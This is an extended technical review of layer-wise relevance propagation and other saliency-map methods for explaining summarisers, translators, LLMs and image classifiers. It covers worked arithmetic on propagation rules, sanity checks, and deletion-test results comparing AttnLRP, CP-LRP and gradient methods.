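To test whether the highlighted words mattered, Tuckey and colleagues combined their 50 maps into one ranking of the article's words. They scored each word by averaging the absolute values of its relevance across the maps. A word with strongly negative relevance therefore counts as important, which makes sense if the aim is to find words that influence the output in either direction. They then deleted the 7% of words with the highest averages (28 words in a 400-word article) and ran the summariser again. For comparison, they deleted the 7% with the lowest averages instead.

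They show the results for two articles. For one, deleting the top 7% reduced the summary to the unknown-word token, repeated over and over, while deleting the bottom 7% did no comparable damage. For the other, they saw no clear difference between the two deletions. They conclude that the map for the first article was "truthful", their word for faithful, and that nobody should draw conclusions from the map for the second.

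The two maps looked equally good. Tuckey and colleagues infer that one cannot tell whether a map is faithful by looking at it, and suspect that the same is true of simpler tasks, where a map might highlight the animal in a photograph without representing what the network did. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for the same conclusion on general grounds. The experiment supports it only to the extent that the deletion test is reliable, because that test determined which map was classed as faithful.

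### What the two articles can support

Tuckey and colleagues adapted their test from the 2017 paper by Arras and colleagues, who deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 film-review sentences and tracked the classifier's accuracy after each deletion. Arras and colleagues also deleted words at random, averaging over 10 runs. On sentences that the classifier had got right, accuracy fell fastest when they deleted words in order of LRP relevance. Tuckey and colleagues, by contrast, report no overall result across many articles, so we don't know whether the maps pass the test for most articles or for very few.

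A summary can change in more ways than a classifier's answer, which is either right or wrong, and Tuckey and colleagues judged the changes by reading. The collapse into unknown-word tokens is dramatic, but the basic model also writes such tokens for ordinary articles, so it may take little to make it repeat them. A numerical measure would have helped, such as the probability that the model gives its original summary after the deletion.

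The choice of control is a bigger problem. Without random deletions, we can't tell whether the summary collapsed because it lost those particular 28 words, the top 7%. Deleting almost any 28 words might have wrecked it, and the bottom 7% could easily be an exception if they were, say, commas and words like "the". A ranking made without any information about the network might pass this test if it put content words above punctuation, or if it favoured the start of the article, where news stories often put their main points.

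For the ranking, Tuckey and colleagues tried averaging the raw relevance, and averaging absolute values with negative relevance scaled down, before settling on plain absolute values because these seemed to give the best results. Trying several options is reasonable, but choosing the one that does best on the examples makes those examples a less convincing test. Tuckey and colleagues leave a mathematical justification for the average to future work.

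Averaging can also hide input words that matter for only one output word. Suppose "goalkeeper" has a relevance of 5 in one map and 0 in the other 49, while "said" has 0.2 in every map. Their averages are 0.1 and 0.2, so "said" ranks higher, even if "goalkeeper" was the reason for one word in the summary. The maps may not be on the same scale either. *Usable XAI* (2024), a survey of explanation methods for language models, warns that scores from different output words are not inherently comparable, and that function words such as "the" often get disproportionately large scores. LRP starts each map from a logit, so the map for an output word with a logit of 12 distributes three times as much relevance as the map for one with a logit of 4.

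Since the 50 maps were nearly identical, their average probably resembled each of them. But the test checked only what the maps had in common, not any single word's map. Anything specific to the map for "police" could be wrong without affecting the result.

The article that showed no clear difference is also hard to interpret. Its map may have been unfaithful, as Tuckey and colleagues think. The article may instead have repeated its main facts, so that the model could recover deleted information from other sentences. Or the summary may have been so generic that it depended little on any particular word. The successful example is better evidence, because its map at least separated words whose deletion damaged the summary from words whose deletion didn't. It supports the claim that LRP can find influential words in a summariser's input, but only for one article and for the summary as a whole.

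### Why the maps may have been so similar

Tuckey and colleagues think that the decoder gets most of its information directly from the encoder, and that attention only slightly changes how the decoder uses it at each step. This would explain why the maps hardly changed without the relevance from attention. It would also explain why the maps resemble each other, because all the relevance that takes the direct route passes through the same final encoder memory.

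The arithmetic is simple. Let Rₖ(t) be the relevance that number k in the encoder's final memory receives when we explain output word t, and let sᵢₖ be the share of it that LRP passes on to article word i. The relevance of word i by this route is:

Rᵢ(t) = Σₖ sᵢₖ × Rₖ(t)

The encoder reads the article once, so the shares are the same for every output word. Suppose the memory has two numbers. "Police" gets 0.5 of the first number's relevance and 0.4 of the second's, "beach" gets 0.1 and 0.2, and other words get the rest. If an output word gives the two numbers relevances of 3 and 1, "police" gets 1.9 and "beach" gets 0.5. If another output word gives them 1 and 3, "police" gets 1.7 and "beach" gets 0.7. The two output words rely mainly on different numbers, but their maps look much alike. The maps will be similar whenever the shares are similar across the memory.

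This shows how LRP could produce identical maps, but not that the network works the way Tuckey and colleagues suggest. Leaving out the relevance from attention changed only the map, and the network still used attention to write the summary. Testing their claim would require switching attention off and checking whether the summary stays roughly the same.

Results from similar experiments on translation models go against this reading. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, set all the attention weights of an LSTM translator to zero, one output word at a time. The model still produced the same word in 9% of cases for function words and 0% for content words, and the function words that stayed the same were all commas. The zeros may have harmed the model partly because it was never trained with them, but the effect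 is large. Britz, Goldie and colleagues (2017), in *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, started the decoder's memory at zero, so that information about the source could arrive only through attention. Their models scored about 22 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. A model without attention, whose decoder started from the encoder's last state, scored 9.98.

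Jiang and Bansal (2018), in *Closed-Book Training to Improve Summarization Encoder Memory*, give evidence against the idea that a summariser relies on attention less than a translator does because a summary can follow from a general idea of the topic. They studied a closely related summariser on the same news articles. They argue that during training most of the error signal reaches the encoder through attention, so the encoder has little reason to store important information in its final memory. To encourage it to do so, they trained the encoder together with a second decoder that had no attention. ROUGE-1 rose from 36.70 to 38.21, even though they dropped the extra decoder when generating summaries. This suggests that the final memory of an ordinary summariser is fairly weak and so probably doesn't carry most of the information.

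There are other possible explanations, and no published test seems to separate them for this summariser. The simplest is that the output was repetitive, since a model that repeats itself should produce similar maps each time. Repetition can't fully explain the similarity, though, because Tuckey and colleagues stopped at 50 words to avoid the worst of it, and the maps agreed even for unrelated words.

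Tuckey and colleagues' use of the signal-take-all rule for attention may also matter. The rule gives the attention weights no relevance, so the maps leave out whatever directed the decoder's attention, which changes sharply between output words. But the weights still affect how much relevance each encoder representation receives, so the maps should have varied with attention if much relevance had reached those representations. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) compared the rule with alternatives on LSTM classifiers, using a word-deletion test that included random deletion, and found that it can detect influential words. Recomputing the 50 maps with a rule that gives the weights some relevance, as AttnLRP does, would show how much this choice mattered.

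Another explanation is that the maps have no contrast. The logit of "police" may be high partly because the article makes many news words likely, and a map of that logit mixes this general effect with whatever favours "police" over "officers". Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, found almost identical LRP maps in image classifiers that have neither attention nor a memory. For each photograph, they made maps for the three most likely classes and for ten random classes, and all the maps highlighted the same objects. They attribute this to the pattern of active neurons, which depends on the photograph and not on the class. To cancel the common part, they subtract a map for the opposite of the class.

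The comparison is limited because Gu and colleagues used the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0 in most layers. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) shows that relevance under this rule converges towards a single pattern as it passes through many layers, which does not happen under the basic rule without ε. Tuckey and colleagues used a form of the ε rule, so their maps need a different explanation, or at least an additional one. An obvious check would be to explain the difference between two logits. Yin and Neubig (2022) recommend this for language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, because a map for a single predicted word merges the evidence for its grammar and its meaning.

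### Later work on summarisers

It would help to know whether the same thing happens in a Transformer, where the decoder gets no starting memory from the encoder and receives the article only through cross-attention. The only repetition found so far is a student course report, Ding and Li's *Visual Analysis of Abstractive Document Summarization*. It applied LRP to a summariser with a BERT encoder and found that the maps again varied little between output words, with most of the relevance on the tokens that separate sentences. If that holds up, the direct route can't be the cause in that model. But Ding and Li wrongly passed relevance through the softmax as if each score affected only its own weight, when every attention weight depends on all the scores. Their numerical test also compared the highlighted sentences with the summary, which measures how similar they are, not whether the model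 used those sentences. The report is therefore little more than a reason to do the experiment properly.

A published version may not exist. *Explainability Meets Text Summarization* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2024) reviews 17 papers that apply explanation methods to summarisers, and none uses LRP. The review is not complete, though, since it leaves out Tuckey and colleagues.

The closest published work on a Transformer summariser tests methods other than layer-wise relevance propagation, and it fixes several of the faults in the 2019 design. In *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, Xu and Durrett (2021) first test whether each word depends on the article. They compare the full summariser, a BART model, with versions given only the summary written so far. On XSum, a collection of news articles with very short summaries, 17.6%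 of the word choices barely depended on the article. After "Sadiq", for instance, the model writes "Khan" with or without it. A saliency map for such a word would still highlight parts of the article, even though the article had little effect on the choice.

For the words that do depend on the article, Xu and Durrett rank its tokens with several methods and test each ranking in four ways: showing the model only the top tokens, masking the top tokens, showing it only the top sentences, and removing the top sentences. They measure how well the model still predicts the word it originally wrote, and compare each method with random choices and with taking the start of the article. Each map explains one word, so there is no averaging over output words. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, did best, and gradient × input did almost as well.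 This is mildly encouraging for LRP, which can be computed as gradient × input with modified operations, but Xu and Durrett did not test LRP itself.

One of their examples shows why a deletion test alone can mislead. The summariser writes "Cameron" after "David" in a summary about a London election, and the method that masks one token at a time ranks "minister" as the most important token in the article. Showing the model only that token raises the probability of "Cameron" from 0.01 to 0.90. Masking it in the full article leaves the probability at 0.99, because the rest of the article is enough to predict the name. The prediction is overdetermined, so a test that only deletes tokens would make "minister" look irrelevant. Something similar could explain the result for Tuckey and colleagues' second article.

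Later tests use far more text. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) took 1,000 CNN/Daily Mail examples, removed the passages that its method marked as important, and measured how the probability of the original response changed in two language models, Vicuna and Llama-3-8B. The relative change was large in both. The method is based on attention, so the result is not evidence about LRP, but the same deletion test would work for relevance maps.

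## What the mathematics guarantees and where it fails

A proof about a propagation rule holds for every input, whereas a deletion experiment tests only the inputs it is run on. A single counterexample is enough to refute a supposed guarantee. Counterexamples often use networks small enough to compute by hand, so it is clear how each input affected the output, but they can't show how often a large trained model has the same problem.

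### Relevance and removal in a linear network

You et al. state that relevance equals the leave-one-out score in a purely linear network, and a small example shows why. Suppose inputs of 2 and 1 feed two hidden neurons. The first neuron computes 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4 and the second computes 1 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 6. The output is twice the first neuron's value minus the second's, which is 8 − 6 = 2.

The ε rule, with ε set to zero, gives the hidden neurons relevances of 8 and −6. The first neuron passes 12 to the first input and −4 to the second. The second neuron passes −2 and −4. The inputs therefore have relevances of 10 and −8. Each equals the original output minus the output when that input is set to zero, which is 2 − (−8) = 10 for the first input and 2 − 10 = −8 for the second.

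The two always match because each hidden neuron's relevance is its sum times its outgoing weight, and the ε rule divides by the same sum. The sum cancels, leaving the input's value times the combined weight of its paths to the output. Removing the input lowers the output by exactly this amount. The effects of several inputs also add up, so removing both inputs changes the output by 10 − 8 = 2, and it makes sense to speak of each input's share.

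This guarantee depends on the rule. The αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0 gives all the relevance, 2, to the first hidden neuron, which passes it all to the first input. The second input gets zero, although removing it would raise the output from 2 to 10. Sharing out the bias also breaks the match with leave-one-out scores. For the neuron with contributions of 3 and −2 and a bias of 1, sharing restores conservation but gives the inputs 3.5 and −1.5, while their leave-one-out scores are still 3 and −2.

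### Multiplying three numbers

Attention multiplies computed numbers, so the match fails there even without curved functions. You et al. apply AttnLRP's half-and-half rule to 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the last step is 6 × 4. The rule assigns a relevance of 12 to the 4 and 12 to the 6, then divides the 6's relevance into 6 each for the 2 and the 3. If the network multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the 3 and 4 get 6 each.

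Setting any of the three factors to zero reduces the output from 24 to 0, whatever order the network multiplies them in. LRP thus violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function get the same explanation.

No rule that conserves relevance could match the leave-one-out scores here, because those add up to 72. But Achtibat and colleagues also give a formula for a product of any number of factors, which would treat the three equally and assign 8 to each. The result depends on the order of multiplication because networks usually multiply two quantities at a time, and the rule then halves the relevance twice along one branch.

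The output depends on the inputs in the same way in both networks, so the difference between their maps doesn't help a developer who wants to know which inputs the output depended on. The difference could be defended for someone studying a network's internal steps, on the grounds that the two maps describe different computations.

You et al. also tested this on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They shrank the images to 14 × 14 pixels and trained small attention networks without a softmax. Such a network gives the same result whether it multiplies queries by keys first or keys by values first. They gave the two versions the same weights, and both classified 85% of the images correctly. Although the versions computed the same function, their AttnLRP maps had a correlation of only 0.79. The maps' correlation with the effect of setting single pixels to zero was 0.07 for one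 version and −0.07 for the other.

The second result is harder to interpret than the first because integrated gradients, which satisfies implementation invariance by design, had a correlation of −0.37 with the same removal scores. Both methods may be poor, or removing one pixel at a time may reveal little about how such a network recognises a digit. The 0.79 doesn't depend on which of these explanations is right.

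In an ordinary Transformer, the softmax sits between the two multiplications, so their order can't be swapped, and You and colleagues only suggest that similar problems may arise there. They note that LRP also violated implementation invariance in image models with batch normalisation, a rescaling step, until researchers merged that step with the layer before it. They propose a similar fix for attention, treating larger blocks of it as single units, but leave others to develop the rule.

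### A token that only opens a gate

The signal-take-all rule avoids splitting a product, but it can miss an input entirely. For example, a network might read "urgent invoice" and multiply a signal of 5 from "invoice" by a gate that is 1 if "urgent" is present and 0.2 if it isn't. The output is 5, and the rule gives all of it to "invoice" and none to "urgent", even though removing "urgent" would lower the output from 5 to 1. The half-and-half rule would give each word 2.5, which is too low for both but does show that both mattered.

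CP-LRP has the same problem in attention. In the earlier translation example, the query from the prefix "The cat" gave "dort" most of the attention, and the head's output was 2. If removing the prefix turned the query into zeros, the attention weights would be equal, the values of 4 and −4 would cancel and the output would fall to 0. The prefix's effect through the query is therefore 2, the entire output. CP-LRP assigns the prefix no relevance through the query, while AttnLRP assigned it about 0.41.

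A token in a trained network rarely does nothing except open a gate. It usually also adds something to the signal and gets relevance for that part, so layer-wise relevance propagation probably underestimates a token's influence more often than it misses that influence completely. This problem matters most in cross-attention, where control and content come from different texts.

### Two errors at the softmax

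Propagating relevance through the softmax, as AttnLRP does, has its own problems. You et al. identify two, one of which is that the softmax produces equal weights even when all the scores are zero. They argue that LRP then spreads relevance evenly over the inputs, although inputs close to zero would have leave-one-out scores close to zero. This objection applies to the rule of Voita et al., which divides the constant part equally between the scores, but it applies less well to AttnLRP, which gives a score of zero no relevance.

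The other error affects AttnLRP directly. Its softmax rule replaces the softmax with a straight line that matches the curve's slope at the actual scores. This approximation works for small changes in the scores, but removing a token can change them a lot. You et al. expect it to fail when the scores are large but similar, because the attention then looks evenly spread even though individual inputs can have a strong effect.

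Suppose two tokens each have a score of 10, and their values are 4 and 0. The weights are 0.5 each, so the output is 2, and so is its relevance. AttnLRP gives 1 to the first value and 1 to the first weight. The softmax rule then gives the first score 10 × (1 − 0.5 × 1) = 5 and the second score 10 × (0 − 0.5 × 1) = −5. But setting the first score to zero moves nearly all the attention to the second token and lowers the output by only about 2. Setting the second score to zero instead raises the output by about 2. With scores of 100, the relevances would be 50 and −50, but the effects would still be about 2 and −2.

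The approximation can also understate a score's importance. If the scores are 10 and 0, the first token gets almost all the attention and the output is close to 4. The curve is nearly flat there, so the first score receives a relevance of about 0.001, even though setting that score to zero would halve the output. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the slope vanishes when one weight is close to 1. They regard this as a problem mainly for a standalone softmax, such as the one that turns logits into probabilities, because inside attention the value still receives its half of the relevance.

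Skipping the softmax avoids both errors but ignores what directs the attention. You et al. found that CP-LRP agreed better than AttnLRP with leave-one-out scores in BERT classifiers, so the softmax rule seems to do more harm than good by that measure, at least in those models.

### Whether a share of relevance is a share of influence

Voita and colleagues argue that because LRP conserves relevance, so that the total is the same in every layer, it measures "the proportion of each token's influence", whereas other methods produce only an abstract score of importance. If they are right, a source share of 0.6 would mean that the source accounted for 60% of the decision.

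But the method doesn't conserve relevance inside attention, where it doubles the total and then rescales it. Achtibat and colleagues show that counting only positive contributions doesn't prevent the doubling. Arras and colleagues (2025) call the rescaling artificial.

Whether rescaling is harmless depends on where it happens. Suppose half of a layer's relevance goes through attention and the other half through the residual connection. Doubling attention's share turns 0.5 and 0.5 into 1 and 0.5. Rescaling inside the attention head restores the original halves. Rescaling only after the two routes join gives 0.67 and 0.33, which also add up to 1, but attention's share is then a third larger than the rules specify. A shift like this could change the balance between source and prefix.

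Strict conservation can also ruin a map. Achtibat and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model how high the 1922 Everest expedition had climbed, and explained one digit of its answer with four versions of the softmax rule. AttnLRP and CP-LRP gave relevances between −4 and 4. Of the other two versions, one shared the softmax's constant part equally among the scores, as Voita and colleagues do, and the other passed relevance straight through. With either one, the values reached about ±10¹⁵ and the map looked like random noise. Both of these versions are meant to conserve relevance, but they can assign it to scores of zero.

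That experiment doesn't fairly test the whole method, because the other layers used AttnLRP's rules. With the positive-only rule, no input to a weighted sum can receive more than the relevance being divided, so such an explosion is less likely. Achtibat and colleagues also report instabilities in preliminary experiments with the variant from Voita and colleagues, so they left it out of their comparison.

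AttnLRP doesn't give exact proportions either, because biases absorb some of the relevance. If they absorb 4 of a logit of 12, the tokens' relevances add up to 8. A token with a relevance of 4 then has a third of the logit but half of the tokens' total relevance.

Even perfect conservation wouldn't make a map faithful. For example, a rule that assigned the whole logit to the first comma in the article would conserve it exactly. Achtibat and colleagues accept this, and also require a faithful decomposition to approximate the original function as closely as possible.

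The idea of a proportion is also a problem because it assumes that the inputs' effects add up to the output. This holds in a linear network, but the effects of the three factors that multiply to 24 add up to 72, and the effects of the two redundant mentions of Lisbon add up to almost nothing. In both cases, a map whose scores add up to the logit must differ from the leave-one-out scores. You et al. cite a broader theoretical result, that no method that scores features one by one can faithfully explain polynomials with correlated inputs, as a reason to score groups of features together.

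Conservation is still useful. It puts relevance on the scale of the output, so a relevance of 4 is a larger share of a logit of 5 than of a logit of 50. It also helps programmers find mistakes in their code. Arras and colleagues note that one can set a model's biases to zero and check whether the relevances add up to the logit. But conservation doesn't imply Voita and colleagues' stronger claim. Even in the small linear network, their positive-only rule gives the second input a share of zero, although removing that input has a large effect.

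### Relevance that belongs to positions

The first lemma in *Revisiting LRP* states that leaving out position relevance breaks conservation. Suppose a number entering the first layer is the sum of 3 from the token and 2 from its position, and receives a relevance of 10. The ε rule gives 6 to the token and 4 to the position, so a map that shows only the token's share no longer adds up to 10. In three sizes of DeiT, an image Transformer, positions accounted for about 17%, 22% and 9% of the relevance.

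A second lemma covers models that apply position information inside attention, as Llama does by rotating queries and keys. In these models, relevance is conserved if each layer's position information keeps its own share. The final map has no such guarantee, because the method adds up only the positive relevance before displaying it. In the paper's reported tests, keeping the positive position relevance of every layer improved the results.

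The third lemma is meant to show that leaving out positions makes maps unfaithful. It describes a single attention layer with two tokens, in which the query and key weights are zero and every value equals the same constant. Attention depends only on the distance between the tokens. Standard LRP gives both tokens zero relevance, although the output isn't zero.

This example is less convincing than it looks. Replacing either token with another word would not change the output, so zero is arguably the right relevance for the words. Deleting the first token would change the output, so whether zero is right depends on whether "without that token" means replacing it or deleting it. The example also leaves out the softmax, which would make the weights add up to 1. Since all the values are equal, the output would then be the same whatever the distance.

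The experiments are better evidence that the missing relevance matters, though the gains vary. On film reviews with a Llama 2 model, a score for how the model's output responds as tokens are added in order of relevance was 0.796 for the new maps and 0.779 for AttnLRP. A measure of error fell from 7.63 with AttnLRP to 6.52. For predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles with Llama 3, the first score rose only from 0.559 to 0.562. In DeiT, the new maps were better at identifying unimportant parts of an image, but AttnLRP did better in three of the six comparisons where the most relevant parts were removed first.

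Surprisingly, maps made from position relevance alone often did about as well as AttnLRP, scoring 0.771 against 0.779 on the film reviews. Position relevance may carry real information, or this kind of test may not separate good maps from mediocre ones very well. All the models were decoder-only language models or image classifiers, so it isn't clear how much a summariser or translator would gain.

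### Positive-only rules and the last layers

Repeated averaging explains the convergence that *When Explanations Lie* found under positive-only rules. Each neuron divides its relevance into nonnegative shares, and passing relevance through many layers mixes these shares until the starting point hardly matters.

Suppose that in every layer the first neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second neuron passes them 40% and 60%. If all the relevance starts at the first neuron, the layer below holds 0.7 and 0.3. If it starts at the second, the layer below holds 0.4 and 0.6. The first neuron's relevance therefore differs by 0.3 between the two cases. The difference falls to 0.09 one layer further down and to about 0.002 after five layers, so two completely different starting points produce almost the same map.

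Negative shares can prevent this. If the first neuron passes on 3 and −2 times its relevance and the second passes on −1 and 2 times its own, each set of shares still adds up to 1, but the results from the two starting points differ by 4 after one layer and by 16 after two. The maps stay distinct, although the numbers grow quickly. This may partly explain why the ε rule tends to produce noisier maps in deep image models.

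The paper measured the effect in two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, on 200 images. The test passed two random sets of relevance back from a late layer and compared their directions. Except under the basic LRP rule and a related method called DeepLIFT, the two ended up almost parallel, with a similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. They also converged under the commonly used αβ setting that includes some negative relevance and gives the positive part double weight. For the same photograph, the positive-only LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable.

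The argument doesn't apply to the basic rule because that rule equals gradient × input in networks built from weighted sums and functions that clip negative numbers to zero. CP-LRP and AttnLRP use the ε rule for their weighted sums in language models, so the argument doesn't apply to them either. It does apply to the translation maps of Voita and colleagues, which use the positive-only rule throughout.

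How much it affects those maps is uncertain, since the experiments covered only image classifiers. Residual connections should slow the mixing, but ResNet-50 has them and still converged. The source's total share of relevance is probably more reliable than the distribution of relevance within the source. The total depends on how much relevance passes from the decoder to the encoder, and some of it passes from the decoder's top layer, close to the output. All of it then goes through the same encoder layers, where positive-only mixing could make the source maps of different output words look alike.

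### Replacing the trained weights with random ones

Researchers can check for this insensitivity without any theory. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed replacing a network's trained weights with random ones and comparing the maps before and after. The weights hold everything the model has learned, so a map that stays the same can't help much in finding what the model learned wrongly. The researchers randomised all the weights at once, cumulatively from the top layer down, or in one layer at a time while the others kept their trained weights.

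*When Explanations Lie* ran the layer-by-layer randomisation test on VGG-16. Positive-only LRP and several related methods produced nearly identical maps even after the researchers randomised some of the layers that process the image. The paper concluded that these methods can't explain the network's decisions, since the last layers largely determine them.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) defended the methods. The team includes several of LRP's original developers, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their arguments can be checked. They tested three image networks on 1,000 photographs, replacing the patches that each map marked as most relevant with blurred copies. Several LRP variants identified influential patches much better than gradient × input and integrated gradients did, although they had done worse than these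 methods when the weights were randomised.

One reason, they argue, is that the randomisation test favours noisy maps. A method scores better when the two maps being compared are less similar, and two maps of pure noise are about as dissimilar as maps can be. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore score very well. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps gradient methods pass.

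Another reason is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Binder and colleagues' formula gives a group of weak signals about a 3% chance of outweighing an equally large group of signals at least ten times as strong, once the weights above are random. In a network with residual connections, most of the signal went around one late layer, so randomising that layer barely changed the scores, and a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

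*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results also depend on the task. On images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the answer, two gradient-based methods passed, including guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test. A map on an ordinary photograph may stay the same because there is only one object to highlight.

The reply weakens the randomisation test as a way to rank methods. Binder and colleagues still accept that changing a network's weights should change its maps, but they recommend using the test only to check whether the change has any effect on the maps. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that maps that barely change represent the input information the network used, and that it is a mistake to read them as scores for each input. Sarpong and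 Commey trace many failures to choices that papers leave unstated, and list modified propagation rules as a common cause of failed sanity checks.

These objections don't apply to the cat and spaniel comparison, which used one trained network and one photograph. No weights were randomised, so a partly intact model can't explain why the maps looked similar. The network gave the two animals different scores for different reasons, but the positive-only maps didn't show the difference. Developers who want to know why a translation model chose one word over another should therefore avoid using the positive-only rule in every layer, whatever they think of the randomisation test.

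## Tests that remove input tokens

To test whether a saliency map ranks the words of a particular text correctly, researchers remove words and run the trained model again. Tests with random weights can't check this, though they can reveal that a method ignores part of a network. Most claims that one LRP variant is more faithful than another are based on removal tests.

### One token at a time, or one after another

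The simplest test computes the correlation between a map's relevances and the leave-one-out scores. You and colleagues use it as their main measure.

A deletion test instead removes tokens one after another without putting them back. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly when the most relevant tokens go first and slowly when the least relevant go first. Plotting the output after each removal gives one curve for each order, and the usual score is the area between them:

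score = average output, least relevant first − average output, most relevant first

Suppose three tokens add 3, 2 and −1 to a logit of 4, and the map gives them these relevances. Removing the most relevant first takes the logit from 4 to 1, then −1, then 0, an average of 1. Removing the least relevant first takes it from 4 to 5, then 3, then 0, an average of 3. The score is the second average minus the first, 3 − 1 = 2. A map that swapped the top two tokens would score 1.5, and one that ranked all three backwards would score −2. Random rankings score 0 on average, because every ranking has a reverse with the opposite score.

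The score depends only on how the relevances rank the tokens. Relevances of 300, 2 and −1 would also score 2, although they greatly exaggerate the first token's share. A deletion test therefore can't support the claim by Voita and colleagues that relevance measures the proportion of each token's influence. Correlation with leave-one-out scores does depend on the sizes of the relevances.

Some papers instead start from an empty text and add tokens. Achtibat and colleagues point out that adding the least relevant tokens first gives the same area as removing the most relevant first, so this test needs no separate theory.

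Arras and colleagues ran an early deletion test of LRP on text in 2017, using an LSTM that rates film reviews. They deleted a word by replacing its embedding with zeros. They tested both the sentences that the classifier had got right and those it had got wrong. In the wrong ones, they first deleted the words with the lowest relevance for the correct class. If negative relevance marks words that count against a class, these deletions should correct some of the predictions, and accuracy did rise. The test was coarse by later standards. It stopped at five words, compared LRP with few other methods, and measured accuracy, which changes only when another class overtakes the predicted one. More recent tests track the logit itself and compare up to a dozen methods.

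### AttnLRP on larger models

Achtibat and colleagues ran deletion tests on LLaMA 2, a decoder-only model with 7 billion parameters. In one task, the model classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. For this task they added a final layer and trained only that layer, and the model reached 93% accuracy. In the other task, the model predicted the next word of Wikipedia articles from the first 512 tokens. They used 4,000 texts per task and removed tokens by setting their embeddings to zero.

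They also tested two models on SQuAD v2, a collection of questions about short passages, without removing any tokens. Flan-T5-XL is an encoder-decoder model, and Mixtral 8x7b is a decoder-only model that sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward blocks. For questions that the model answered correctly, they counted how often the token with the highest relevance was part of the answer in the passage. They call this a measure of plausibility and acknowledge that the assumption behind it, that the model relied only on the answer itself, is not entirely accurate.

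| Method | LLaMA 2, film reviews (deletion score) | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia (deletion score) | Mixtral, top token in answer | Flan-T5, top token in answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% | 94% |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% | 91% |
| Attention combined across layers, weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% | 94% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% | 10% |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% | 60% |
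| AtMan, which suppresses attention to tokens | −0.20 | 3.31 | 86% | 88% |
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 3% | 3% |

AttnLRP had the best deletion score on both tasks. The standard errors were about 0.05 for the reviews and 0.13 for Wikipedia, so chance in the selection of texts doesn't explain its lead. About half of its gain over CP-LRP came from its half-and-half rule for the gates in LLaMA 2's feed-forward blocks. The original CP-LRP paper didn't discuss such gates, so Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP by treating them as constants. The rest of the gain came from attention. When they replaced only CP-LRP's attention rules with AttnLRP's, the score rose from 1.72 to 2.09 on the reviews and from 7.85 to 9.49 on Wikipedia.

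The same thing happened on a larger scale in Mixtral, where CP-LRP's top token was in the answer only half the time. AttnLRP's attention rules raised this to 70%, its rule for gates to 78%, and its rule for the router, which chooses feed-forward blocks, to 96%. CP-LRP and AttnLRP were nearly equal in Flan-T5, which has neither gates nor a router.

Both variants did well on Flan-T5, which is the closest of these models to a summariser or translator. The gradient-weighted attention method also reached 94%, but its maps were more diffuse. The overlap between its positively scored tokens and the answer was 0.53, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.84 for AttnLRP and 0.83 for CP-LRP.

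Still, this isn't a removal test, and it doesn't cover the target prefix. Achtibat and colleagues explained only the first token of each Flan-T5 answer, which has no generated tokens before it. CP-LRP and AttnLRP differ most in how they treat the prefix's effect on cross-attention, so this experiment can't show which of them handles that effect better.

### The same methods on BERT

You et al. reached a different conclusion about BERT, an encoder-only model. They used two versions that other developers had trained to classify film reviews, one for single sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and the other for whole reviews from IMDB. They removed a token by masking it out of the attention calculation, so that no other token could attend to it, and measured the change in the logit of the predicted class.

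| Ranking | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: deletion score | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention combined across layers | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

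On the single sentences, CP-LRP agreed far better with the leave-one-out scores, but AttnLRP had a slightly higher deletion score. On the full reviews, their correlations with the leave-one-out scores were almost equal, and CP-LRP had the higher deletion score. Both did much better than the other methods on every measure, so the evidence that LRP maps contain real information about BERT is stronger than the evidence that either variant is better.

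The deletion score is based on two curves, and on SST each variant did better on one of them. Removing the most relevant tokens first gave an area under the curve of 0.05 for AttnLRP and 0.22 for CP-LRP (lower is better), so AttnLRP was better at finding the tokens the classifier needed. Removing the least relevant tokens first gave 0.88 for AttnLRP and 1.00 for CP-LRP (higher is better), so CP-LRP was better at finding tokens the classifier could do without.

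The 0.04 difference between the deletion scores of AttnLRP and CP-LRP on SST doesn't support a strong conclusion, because changing how attention is treated in just one of the twelve layers can move the score by more than that. You and colleagues also started from AttnLRP and applied CP-LRP's treatment of attention in one layer at a time. This lowered the deletion score from 0.83 to 0.74 in layer 7 and raised it to 0.93 in layer 10.

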